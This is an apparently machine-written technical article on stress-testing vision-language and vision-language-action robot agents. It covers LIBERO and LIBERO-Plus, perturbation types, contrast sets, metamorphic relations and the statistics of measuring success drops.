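# Stress-testing vision-language agents with altered scenes and instructions

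## Vision-language agents and how they are tested

A vision-language agent is a system that receives images and a written instruction and chooses actions to carry out the instruction. The images may come from a robot's cameras or a computer screen, and the actions may be arm movements or mouse clicks. Developers usually test an agent by running it on a fixed set of tasks and counting how many it completes. A stress test makes controlled changes to the scene or wording of tasks the agent already completes and measures how many it then fails.

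For example, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper might stand at a table that holds a banana, a bowl and a mug. One camera films the table, another sits on the arm's wrist, and the instruction reads "put the banana in the bowl". The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the starting scene until the banana is in the bowl, the attempt fails or time runs out. The *success rate* is the share of rollouts that reach the goal. The *clean test* is the task as its designers first set it up, and testers compare the success rate on every altered version with the success rate on this test.

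A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the scene, the image or the instruction. Testers sort perturbations by *axis*, which is what they change, such as lighting, camera position or wording, and by *severity*, which is how strong the change is. Dimming the lamp over the banana to 80% of its usual brightness is a mild perturbation on the lighting axis, and dimming it to 20% is a severe one.

### Robots, tools and screens

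A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a single neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Developers make one by taking a vision-language model, which already processes images and text together, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, the model that Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) set out to improve in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, was trained on a million such recordings. At each step it outputs seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. Their version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs eight steps at a time on simulated tasks, and the arm executes all eight before the network receives another image. If someone nudges the target object during those steps, the arm keeps moving toward the object's old position. Newer VLA models control more than an arm, and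 Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, moves an entire humanoid from the feet to the fingertips.

A general-purpose model can also operate a robot without robot-specific training by calling it as a tool, as it might call a calculator. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares this to a puppeteer working a puppet. In *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra receives three camera views of a simulated two-armed robot and the measured positions of both arms. The model returns either `move_eef`, which gives a target position, orientation and gripper opening, or `give_up`. Ordinary planning code, with no learned components, works out how to move the joints to reach the target. For the banana, the model would send a point above the fruit, receive new images and the gripper's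 remaining distance from its target, then send a lower point, and so on.

The harness, the software between such a model and its robot, strongly affects the result. Wang and colleagues kept GPT-6 Astra fixed and changed the harness. They preserved the full image history, stopped each motion after 20 control steps, added estimated depth, let the model run code to compute coordinates and lifted the limit on the number of decisions. The score on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, rose from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100. A test result therefore measures the model and the harness together. Agents can also differ in the level of command they use. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several forms of control over the same kinds of robot, from direct motor commands to more abstract ones. Isola adds that these agents still leave long gaps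 between commands and may be less reliable than dedicated robot software. Some systems combine the two designs. Parada describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the steps of a long task and leaves the movements to the VLA model.

The loop is much the same on a computer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. A computer-use agent gets a picture of the screen, works out what to do next and issues a mouse click or key press, which the operating system carries out. The standard test is OSWorld, which runs a full desktop inside a virtual machine. Each task consists of an instruction, a saved snapshot of the machine from which every attempt starts, and a script that checks the machine's final state (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). When OSWorld first appeared,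 the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people, and by July 2026 the leading agents exceeded 85% on the version called OSWorld-Verified (*Desktop-Delta Bench*, 2026). Agents have more room to improve on longer tasks. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and the best system completes 20.6% of them in full.

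### LIBERO

Much of the evidence on robot agents comes from one simulated benchmark, *LIBERO*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built it to study whether a robot that learns tasks one after another remembers and can use what it learned earlier. They generated 130 household-style tasks for a simulated arm, and human operators recorded 50 demonstrations of each by steering the arm with a hand controller.

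Formally, a LIBERO task is a pair (μ₀, g). The first part, μ₀, is a distribution over starting scenes: which objects are present, where they may lie, whether a drawer starts open. The second, g, is a function from the state of the simulated world to 0 or 1, and Liu and colleagues write it as a conjunction of simple facts such as Open(drawer) or On(bowl, plate). For the running example it would be In(banana, bowl). The simulation stops as soon as every fact in the list holds. Over N rollouts the success rate is then

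(1/N) · Σᵢ g(final state of rollout i).

This checker uses object positions from the simulator, not the camera images, so a tester can dim the lamp or blur the picture without affecting the scoring. It also doesn't measure how the arm completes the task, so an arm that knocks the mug off the table on its way to the bowl still scores 1.

VLA researchers mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the arm has to put a bowl on a plate, and the scene contains two bowls that differ only in position. LIBERO-Object changes the object to pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement and changes only what the arm should do with them, so the policy can't tell the task from the opening image and has to use the wording. LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks, which Liu and colleagues split off from a suite of a hundred. Researchers usually run each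 task 50 times, for 2,000 rollouts in all. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) puts the 95% margin of error for that many rollouts at about 1.2 percentage points. The same calculation gives a margin of nearly 8 points for a single task with 50 rollouts.

Scores on the unaltered benchmark have risen close to 100%. Kim and colleagues raised OpenVLA's average over the four suites from 76.5% to 97.1% by changing how they fine-tuned it. *Beyond Which* (2026) compares models with scores ranging from about 75% for Octo, a 2024 model, to 98.5% for ACoT-VLA, a 2026 model. General-purpose models that have not been trained on the benchmark do worse. Tang and colleagues measured GPT-6 Astra at 49.3% with a medium reasoning budget and 80.6% with the maximum.

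These figures can vary widely between papers, even for the same model. Kim and colleagues report 94.2% for π₀, a widely used VLA model, but Grachev and colleagues got 71.9% when they ran a publicly released copy. UniVLA scores 95.2% in *Beyond Which* and 79% in the clean runs of *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). *LIBERO-MOR* stops every attempt at 220 steps, which may be part of the reason for the lower score. Measuring how much a perturbation lowers a model's score therefore requires rerunning the clean test on the same copy of the model with the same settings. If a published score is used as the baseline instead, a difference in set-up could look like a weakness in the policy.

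A score of 97% also doesn't show how the policy achieves it. Grachev and colleagues tested how well a program could do by lookup alone. They stored every second frame of 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, about 137,000 entries, each with the movements that followed it. At test time, their program finds the 13 stored moments most similar to the present one, no two from the same demonstration, and executes a weighted average of what the demonstrator did next. It completed 91.7% of rollouts with no trained policy. When they removed the instruction from the comparison, success dropped by 27.1 points, so the program still completed about 65% of rollouts without access to the instruction. This doesn't prove that a given VLA model works by lookup, but it does mean that a score above 90% on the unaltered benchmark is weak evidence of anything more.

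That is the main reason researchers built altered versions. But on the best known of these, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the lookup program lost only 9.3 points, less than any of the nine trained models that Grachev and colleagues ran beside it. A small drop under perturbation suggests a policy is reliable, but on this evidence it doesn't show that the policy generalises in any deep sense.

### From enlarging training data to altering tests

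The main technique for making altered test sets comes from data augmentation, in which developers modify existing training examples to make new ones. A developer can mirror labelled photographs of fruit, crop them or shift their colours without having to relabel them, since the label "banana" still applies to a mirrored banana. Augmenting robot data takes more care because changing an image can also require changing the recorded movements and the instruction. If the image is mirrored, for example, left and right must be swapped in both.

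The same operations can produce test questions. A tester keeps the dimmed photographs out of the training data and measures how many the trained network still gets right. The landmark test in image classification is ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). As Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) describe it in *VLM-RobustBench*, it applies families of noise, blur, weather effects and other distortions to images, each at calibrated levels of severity. The scale is based on the assumption that a stronger distortion makes a harder test. Saxena and colleagues checked this on nine vision-language models and found that how bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. A strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which scrambles fine detail slightly, lowered it by 8.1. Severity levels therefore rank tests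 by difficulty within one type of distortion at best, and "mild" levels of different types need not be comparable.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in language research. Unlike ImageNet-C, which leaves the right answer unchanged, a contrast set makes small edits that may change it, to test where a classifier draws the line between answers. *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* (Anwar, Gupta and Thomason, 2024), which applies the idea to robots, gives the example of a glowing review with "Yeah, right!" added at the end. The sarcasm makes the review negative, but a classifier that merely counts positive words will miss the change.

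Robot researchers then began to vary one factor at a time. Factor World (2023), by Annie Xie and colleagues, split the gap between a robot policy's performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions into separate factors, so that researchers could trace a drop in success to one of them. THE COLOSSEUM (2024), by Pumacay and colleagues, turned this kind of environmental variation into a benchmark for robot manipulation. Anwar and colleagues cite it for the finding that results in simulation correlate with results on real robots, even where the two don't match exactly.

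In LIBERO-MOR, a late-2026 example of this method, Chen and colleagues apply 22 perturbations, one per rollout, at three severities, to the 40 LIBERO tasks with five random seeds each. Each of the resulting 13,200 altered rollouts per model is paired with a clean run of the same task and seed and scored by the original checker. Across seven VLA models, success rates fell from 79–97% on clean runs to 40–63% on altered ones. The ranking changed, with AVA-VLA beating CogACT by one point on clean runs but trailing it by almost nine on altered ones. Models also differed in how much severity affected them. π₀.₅ kept 67% of its clean success rate under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and almost none under strong blur, whereas TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three levels.

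Augmentation and testing share techniques, so a test can repeat alterations used in training. If developers have trained a policy on blurred images, a blur test measures how well that training worked rather than how the policy copes with something unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues introduced their perturbations only at test time, but a model's earlier training may still have included similar augmentation.

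### Who picks the test condition

In every test described so far, a designer lists the axes and severities before running the policy. For the banana task, the list might include four lamp settings, five camera positions and ten rewordings. Because the designer changes one thing at a time, a drop in success has a known cause. However, the overall average depends on how many perturbations of each kind are on the list. LIBERO-MOR includes ten perturbations of the camera image and only two of the physical scene, so vision counts five times as much in its average. Scene changes also did the least damage, so a designer who had listed more of them would very likely have reported greater robustness.

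In adversarial testing, a search chooses the test conditions. The tester runs the policy, observes where it does badly, and uses the result to pick the next lamp angle or phrasing, until the policy fails and the arm reaches for the mug. The search produces one or more failures found for that particular policy. It can vary the same factors a designer would have listed, but it uses the policy's mistakes to move towards the worst conditions. The success rate under these conditions is therefore a poor guide to how the policy performs in ordinary use. Saxena and colleagues make the same distinction for single images, between worst-case attacks and distortions that arise without anyone intending harm.

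A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and use that no tester designed. For example, the robot may be in a new kitchen where the banana has gone brown and the user points and says "pop that in there." Tests under such conditions come closest to showing a buyer how well the agent will work in use, but several things change at once, so the cause of a failure is seldom clear. Designed tests cost much less to run and repeat, but they may not predict results under natural shifts. In image classification, robustness to synthetic corruptions has been a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts.

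## What a perturbed test set can measure

A designed test is informative only if the tester knows how the change to the scene or instruction should affect the agent. Anwar and colleagues treat a policy as a function f that takes an instruction l and a starting scene s and produces a behaviour b, written f(l, s) → b. Each test pairs an instruction and a scene with the behaviour a person would want. The tester can change either l or s, and the right behaviour may stay the same or change too, so there are four types of perturbation. In the names of these types, Δ means "change" and the letters show what changes.

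| Type | What the tester changes | Correct behaviour | Banana example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔL | Instruction | Same | "Place the banana inside the bowl" |
| ΔLB | Instruction | Different | "Put the banana in the mug" |
| ΔS | Scene | Same | A sponge appears at the far edge of the table |
| ΔSB | Scene | Different | The bowl and the mug trade places |

"Behaviour" covers the arm's path as well as the end result. When the bowl and the mug swap positions, the goal is still In(banana, bowl), so LIBERO's checker needs no editing, but the arm has to carry the banana to a different place. A policy that has memorised where to open the gripper will drop the banana in the mug.

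### Why a test set needs both kinds

Suppose a policy ignores its instruction, so that f(l, s) = h(s) for some function h of the scene alone. Rewording the instruction can't change h(s), so the policy's success rate on ΔL tests equals its clean success rate, and the tester records perfect robustness to language. But the policy fails every ΔLB test, because the arm still puts the banana in the bowl. Similarly, an arm that replays one memorised motion can pass every ΔS test, but it fails when the bowl moves.

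A test set with only behaviour-changing tests, by contrast, cannot show whether a policy behaves the same when a change should not matter. For example, a policy might respond correctly when "bowl" becomes "mug" but still go wrong when "put" becomes "place".

Real policies can come close to ignoring language. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of language test on four VLA models in *OGAM*. All four completed the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with the original wording. On 130 paraphrases, 13 per task, OpenVLA succeeded 48% of the time, UniVLA 81%, OpenVLA-OFT 88% and π₀.₅ 92%. The team then recombined familiar verbs and objects into new instructions for one of the scenes. A robot could carry out 24 of these, but none of the models completed any of them, even though π₀.₅ had seemed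 fairly dependable on the paraphrases.

That zero could mean that the models didn't understand the new instructions, or that they understood them but had never learned the movements. Reviewers' notes on OpenVLA suggest the first, since in 17 of the 24 rollouts it carried out or visibly attempted one of its ten trained tasks instead. These models do use language, because a model can't complete all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks without using the wording. More likely, they treat a new instruction as if it were one of the ten they know. The safest ΔLB test swaps in an instruction that the policy already carries out from the same scene, because a failure then can't come from a missing movement. That test is also easier, and these four models pass it.

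### Contrast sets on a simulated and a physical robot

Testing a physical robot requires someone to lay out each new scene by hand, so Anwar and colleagues asked whether small alterations to a few scenes could replace many fresh ones. They measured effort as the distance that experimenters move objects between runs, so changing only the instruction counts as zero effort.

Their first experiment used Language-Table, a simulator in which an arm pushes coloured blocks around a table according to written instructions. They sampled 250 test instances across five task categories for each of three random seeds. They measured success weighted by path length (SPL), under which a failure scores 0 and a success scores less the further the arm strays from the most efficient path.

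They applied four behaviour-changing perturbations. Two changed the instruction. One swapped the names of the block to push and the block to push it towards, and the other reversed directions, so that "upper left" became "lower right". The other two changed the scene, each by moving one of those blocks. They left out behaviour-preserving changes because they didn't reset the table between related runs. After a successful run, a reworded version of the same task would have started with its goal already reached.

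Reversing the directions in the instructions brought the policy's score well below its average. In one case, Anwar and colleagues changed "right" to "left" and the policy still pushed the block to the right. The policy scored better when they swapped the names of the blocks, so it was using some of the instruction. The average over the whole test set would not have shown that the weakness was in direction words.

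The contrast sets also allowed more runs for the same effort. The standard 250 tests required moving blocks a total of 281 metres. For that distance, the team could run about 400 tests if they changed only instructions, or 380 with all four perturbations. Language changes alone underestimated the score on the standard test set, and scene changes alone overestimated it. Using all four perturbations gave the closest estimate. Some of that accuracy must come from errors cancelling out, so it depends on the mix of perturbations and might not carry over to a different policy. The team also tried issuing new instructions continuously and resetting the table only when a task became impossible, which took even less effort but estimated the score poorly.

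The second experiment used a Locobot, a small wheeled robot, in a mock studio apartment. Five recruited participants each designed a furniture layout and gave a spoken route through it, with two places to reach. The robot earned 50% for reaching the first place and 100% for reaching both. The team applied each of the four types of perturbation once to each layout, which made 25 tests including the five originals. They ran each test three times, for 75 runs. Setting up a new layout meant moving furniture 8.8 metres on average, while creating all four altered versions of a layout meant moving it about one metre in total. The average score on the contrast set settled close to the score on the original tests.

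This policy's problem was roughly the opposite of ignoring its instruction. It scored 13% above the contrast set's average on the behaviour-changing tests and below average on the behaviour-preserving ones. The robot averaged 100% over three runs when told to pass the lamp and the plants and stop at the bookshelf, but 33% on a reworded version of that instruction in the same room. The example is evidence of a weakness, but each type's score comes from only 15 runs in five layouts, so the percentages are a less reliable guide to its size.

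Anwar and colleagues also limit their aim to estimating the score on a particular sample of tests. They assume that the sample represents the situations of interest and that the altered tests stay within those situations. A contrast set built around five tidy apartments therefore doesn't estimate performance in a cluttered one.

### From a list of axes to a scored test

In simulation, a program can generate thousands of altered tests from the axes and settings a tester chooses. With four lamp settings, five camera positions and ten wordings, the banana task has 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 combinations. If that is too many to run, the tester can use pairwise coverage, a software testing method that selects combinations so that every pair of settings from different axes appears together at least once. Here 50 combinations are enough, but they can miss a failure that occurs only when one particular lamp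 setting, camera position and wording appear together.

Darwish and colleagues used this method to generate their new instructions. They took templates such as "put ⟨object⟩ in ⟨destination⟩" from the benchmark and the list of objects from the scene's description. Filling in every slot gave 234 candidates, and pairwise coverage reduced them to 90. Three of these were original benchmark tasks, which left 87 new ones.

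Many generated tests make no sense, so the next step is a validity filter. Darwish and colleagues had a language model label each instruction as feasible, infeasible or hazardous in its scene, and a person then labelled them without seeing the model's answers. The model labelled 24 feasible, 62 infeasible and one hazardous, and the person agreed on 74 of the 87 (85%). Most of the disagreements were about what "in" means when the destination isn't a container. For example, "put the bowl in the plate" could be read as putting the bowl on top of the plate or as an impossible instruction.

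Filtering mistakes directly affect the score. If 5% of the altered tests are impossible, a flawless agent scores 95% and appears to have a weakness it doesn't have. The filter also has to be independent of the policy under test. If the tester discards altered scenes as "too hard" because the policy failed on them, the remaining tests will make the policy look more robust than it is.

Darwish and colleagues kept the infeasible instructions to see what the models would do with them. In 13 of the 87 rollouts, OpenVLA did something hazardous that nobody had requested, such as tipping over a wine bottle during a failed grasp. A success rate would not distinguish those rollouts from failures in which the arm stayed still.

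The tester then runs and scores the clean and altered tests. Darwish and colleagues could use LIBERO's original checker for their paraphrases. The new instructions had no checker, so people had to review the rollouts and write notes on what the robot did.

### The oracle problem

People can review a few hundred rollouts, but not a hundred thousand, so large test sets need automated checking. Software testers call any procedure that decides whether an output is correct an *oracle*, and they call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. Behaviour-preserving changes mostly avoid this problem because the original goal still applies. Behaviour-changing tests need a new goal, which is easy to write for "put the banana in the mug" but harder for the many loosely worded instructions people give.

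Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, point out that goal checkers like LIBERO's also miss collisions, dropped objects and needlessly long paths. Some researchers are trying to automate more thorough oracles. *MANGO* (2026) generates detailed checks from the written instruction, and *VISOR* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the judge. With either method, the tester has to find out how often the automated oracle is wrong.

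Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs have the right relation to each other, without the tester knowing whether either is correct. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSpace*, explain it with the sine function. A programmer may not know the sine of some long decimal x, but sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug. In general, the tester transforms an input x into x′, runs the system on both and checks whether the pair of outputs satisfies a condition, called a metamorphic relation.

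Valle and colleagues wrote five such relations for VLA models, and they fit closely with the four types of perturbation. Three are for changes that should leave the arm's path alone: replacing a verb with a synonym, adding an irrelevant object and changing the brightness. For these, the distance between the two paths should be at most some tolerance δ. The other two are for changes that should alter the path. When "pick the apple" becomes "don't pick the apple", the paths should differ by at least δ. When the target moves by a distance ‖Δp‖, the path should shift roughly in proportion:

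α‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β‖Δp‖.

If the tester moves the banana 10 cm and sets α = 0.5 and β = 2, the agent's path should shift by 5 to 20 cm. This shift, d, is the Fréchet distance between the original path and the new one, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back.

One study tested five vision-language-action (VLA) models on four simulated tasks. It started from 1,864 tests that the models had passed according to an ordinary goal checker and applied all five relations to each, giving 9,320 pairs. It then compared what the goal checker and the relations flagged at three tolerances. The last column shows the share of all pairs that broke their relation.

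| Tolerance | Goal checker only | Relation only | Both | Pairs breaking the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 77% |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 48% |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 25% |

(The text of the paper has 8,882 where the table has 882, but only 882 fits the stated total of 5,177.)

We can't learn much about the models from the size of these counts, because Valle and colleagues chose the tolerances from an early look at their own data, at around the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances. We would therefore expect roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of the consistency tests to fail whatever the models were like, and the last column is close to that. It would be better to base the tolerances on how far apart two runs of the same unaltered task end up.

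Two experts watched videos of 192 failures. Those caught only by the goal checker were mostly unfinished tasks or steps in the wrong order, while those caught by the relations were often collisions, unsteady control or roundabout paths. Adding an irrelevant object broke its relation most often, in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task at the loosest tolerance. However, the added object stood only 10 cm from the target, and the arm might reasonably swing wider to avoid it. A broken relation is therefore a reason to look at the rollout, but some broken relations will turn out to be harmless.

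A satisfied relation is weak evidence too. An arm that never moves satisfies all three consistency relations. After "don't pick the apple", an arm that sweeps everything off the table satisfies the relation for negation, which only requires a different path. Xu and colleagues found the same limit when they tested six vision-language models on spatial questions about images from navigation and other tasks. One of their relations was that if A is east of B and B is east of C, then A is east of C. The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, broke a relation in 43% to 54% of 30,300 test cases. On the same runs, their method and five existing benchmarks together found 1,080 errors that human reviewers considered meaningful. The relations missed 8.5% of these errors because the model's answers were wrong but agreed with each other. For example, a model placed A to the left of B and B to the right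 of A when the reverse was true. The real share of missed errors may be higher, since the count leaves out any error that all the methods missed.

### Measuring the loss

A tester can express the loss in performance in two ways. The success drop is the clean success rate minus the success rate under perturbation, and relative robustness is the perturbed rate divided by the clean rate. These measures can rank models differently. When *LIBERO-Plus* changed the arm's starting pose, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.1% and π₀'s fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. π₀ did worse by success drop, losing 87.6 points against OpenVLA's 72.4, but slightly better by relative robustness, keeping 7.0% of its clean success rate against 5.4%. Both models failed almost completely, and OpenVLA's drop was smaller only because its clean success rate was lower. It's best to report both success rates alongside either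 measure.

A tester also needs to know how much of a drop could be luck. Suppose a tester runs the banana task from 200 starting scenes, once clean and once with the lamp dimmed. The policy succeeds in 190 of the clean runs. With the lamp dimmed, it fails in 45 of those 190 scenes and succeeds in 5 of the 10 where it had failed, for a total of 150 successes. The success rate falls from 95% to 75%, a drop of 20 points, and relative robustness is 150/190, or 79%.

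Because each dimmed run has a clean partner, the tester can work with the differences, as LIBERO-MOR's paired design also allows. A lost success counts as 1, a gained one as −1 and an unchanged result as 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formulas for evaluations of language models. With L losses and G gains in n pairs, the standard error of the drop is approximately

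√( [ (L + G)/n − ((L − G)/n)² ] / n ).

Here that is √((0.25 − 0.04)/200), or 3.24 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the drop is 20 points plus or minus about 6.4. If the tester had used different scenes for the clean and dimmed runs, the standard error would come from adding the variances of the two success rates:

√( (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25)/200 ) = 3.43 points,

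which gives plus or minus 6.7.

Pairing helps only a little here because the policy almost always succeeds on the clean test, so few scenes are hard in both sets of runs. If the policy had instead gone from 120 successes to 80, with the same 45 losses and 5 gains, the paired margin would still be 6.4 points, but the unpaired margin would be 9.6. Pairing is most useful when a policy's success rate is middling, as it tends to be on unfamiliar or long tasks.

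The five gains probably came from the policy's behaviour varying from run to run, rather than from the dimmed lamp helping the arm. If so, some of the 45 losses are luck too. A tester who starts only from clean successes, as Valle and colleagues did, can't see any gains, and would report that dimming broke 45 of 190 tests, or 24%. Running the clean test a second time shows how many of those would have failed anyway. Repeated runs also narrow the interval, though with diminishing returns. In Miller's worked example, running every test twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires new tests.

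Physical robots rarely get 200 runs. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies to sets of ten trials. With an observed success rate p over n trials and z = 1.96, its ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

With 20 trials each, the success rates are still 95% and 75%, but the intervals now overlap. The interval runs from 76% to 99% for 19 successes and from 53% to 89% for 15. Pairing the trials doesn't make so small a test conclusive. Suppose the policy lost five successes and gained one. If dimming were harmless, each of the six changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time.

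The same uncertainty affects comparisons between policies. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares one policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials with another that succeeded in 11 of 17, and estimates an 11% chance that the second is actually better. Larger samples reduce this uncertainty. When introducing its RoboLab simulator, NVIDIA calculated that an observed success rate of 90% has an interval from 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 rollouts and from 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030. When running many rollouts is impractical, testers can use a sequential method, which lets them stop once the evidence is strong enough without invalidating the result. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports needing up to 70% fewer rollouts this way than with a fixed number of trials. It also reports that scores with partial credit distinguish policies faster than plain success and failure.

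Many generated tests are variants of the same original. The 10,030 altered tasks in *LIBERO-Plus* come from 40 base tasks, with about 250 variants of each. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) treats the roughly 2,500 tasks in each suite as independent and gets a standard error below one percentage point. But a policy that is bad at opening a particular drawer will fail many of that task's 250 variants, so the results are correlated. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for this correlation. The clustered error was 1.88 times as large as the ordinary one on MGSM, a set of maths questions each asked in many languages, and about three times as large on a reading test.

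For a suite of ten base tasks with 250 variants each, even a correlation of 0.05 between variants of the same task would multiply the standard error by √(1 + 249 × 0.05), or about 3.7. At a success rate of 75%, the standard error would rise from 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points. The smaller figure is fine for comparing two policies on exactly these tasks, but it is far too low for predicting how a policy will do on tasks outside the benchmark.

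### Weighting the axes

Testers usually want one overall number as well. If axis a contributes n_a of the N altered tests and the policy's success rate on it is S_a, the overall success rate is

S = Σ (n_a / N) · S_a.

Each axis counts in proportion to its number of tests, which is why image perturbations dominate LIBERO-MOR's average.

Averaging the axes equally removes that problem, but the score still depends on which axes are included. *LIBERO-Plus* has seven axes: camera, robot starting pose, language, light, background, noise and layout. An equal average over all seven gives π₀ 55.9% and its variant π₀-fast 63.0%. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports an average over only noise, light and background. On those three axes, π₀ would score 79.2% and π₀-fast 72.2%. The ranking reverses mainly because π₀ does very badly when the camera moves,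 and the shorter list has no camera changes.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, argue against a single score for this reason. They ran six robot models on LIBERO and two of its altered versions, and they say there is no objective way to weigh a loss on one axis against a gain on another. Their results also show that tests with the same label can measure different things. They used two sets of altered instructions, both meant to measure sensitivity to language. The models averaged 84% success on one set, where GR00T-N1.7 ranked fifth of six, and 71% on the other, where it ranked third. Six models are too few for firm conclusions about rankings, but a tester who reports "language robustness" needs to say which rewordings were used.

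One defensible way to choose weights is to match how often each change occurs where the agent will work. For a warehouse with fixed cameras and steady lighting, testers could reasonably give most of the weight to object positions and wording. Most testers lack data on these frequencies, so they're better off publishing the score for each axis and letting readers apply their own weights.

Scores for separate axes don't measure the effect of two changes together, so a tester has to run the combination as well. *LIBERO-Plus* defines the compositionality gap to measure this interaction. Here s₀₀ is the clean success rate, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are the rates under each change alone, and s₁₁ is the rate under both. The gap is a covariance computed over successful rollouts, and it has the same sign as s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁. It is zero when the fraction of clean success kept under both changes equals the product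 of the fractions kept under each. If a policy keeps 80% of its clean success rate under a dimmed lamp and 50% under a shifted camera, a zero gap means it keeps 40% under both. If it keeps only 25%, the gap is negative, and the combination is harder than the separate results suggest.

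## Scene changes in simulation

A tester can easily change a simulated scene by editing its file, for example to put the banana under a red lamp or on a brick-patterned table. LIBERO's goal checker still works without changes. *LIBERO-Plus* generated its 10,030 altered tasks this way. It first appeared in October 2025 and then in 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

### How LIBERO-Plus alters a scene

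One of the seven axes rewrites the instruction. The other six change the scene, the robot or the camera image.

| Axis | What the program changes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and direction of the camera that films the table | 1.01 to 2 times the usual distance; 15° to 75° around the scene; turned by 2° to 10° |
| Robot start | Joint angles at which the arm begins | 0.1 to 0.5 |
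| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows on or off | Varies |
| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface | 950 textures |
| Noise | Motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur, fog | Five strengths each |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a new position and orientation for the target | 416 extra objects to draw from |

The camera axis does not change the wrist camera, so models that use the wrist camera keep a familiar view. *LIBERO-Plus* reports 21 components across the seven axes, but its appendix defines only 20.

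The abstract calls these perturbations modest, which is fair for a camera turned by 2° but not for one swung 75° around the table or moved to twice its usual distance. The size of the change in starting pose is unclear because the appendix gives 0.1 to 0.5 with no unit, while the labels on its sample images put the overall change in joint angles above 3.

To build the test set, the team generated 500 variants per axis for each of the four suites, or 14,000 in total, and ran several models on them. They then removed the variants that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the mix of components. This cut the background axis from 2,000 variants to 1,076 and the light axis to 1,142, but left about 1,600 each for camera and noise. All ten models scored higher on light and background after the filtering, even though removing variants that models solve should lower scores, so the rebalancing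 presumably mattered more than the removals on those axes. Scores on the 14,000 candidates and on the final 10,030 are therefore not interchangeable, and the paper reports both.

The team also sorted the final tasks into five levels of difficulty by running four models from 2024 and 2025 (OpenVLA-OFT, π₀, π₀-fast and UniVLA). All four solved the tasks at level 1, three solved those at level 2, and so on up to level 5, which none solved. The levels measure how hard a task was for these models, not how far the camera moved, so the four models' success rates fall from level to level by definition.

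### Which changes do the most damage

The table gives success rates in per cent on the 14,000 candidates for six of the ten models, and the mean over all ten.

| Model | Clean | Camera | Robot start | Noise | Layout | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
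| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| Mean of all ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most on average. Both changes disrupt the link between image and movement that a policy learns from demonstrations with one fixed camera and one usual starting pose. Moving the camera puts the banana in a different part of the image, although the correct movement stays the same. If the arm starts in a different pose, it needs a new path to the banana, which hasn't moved.

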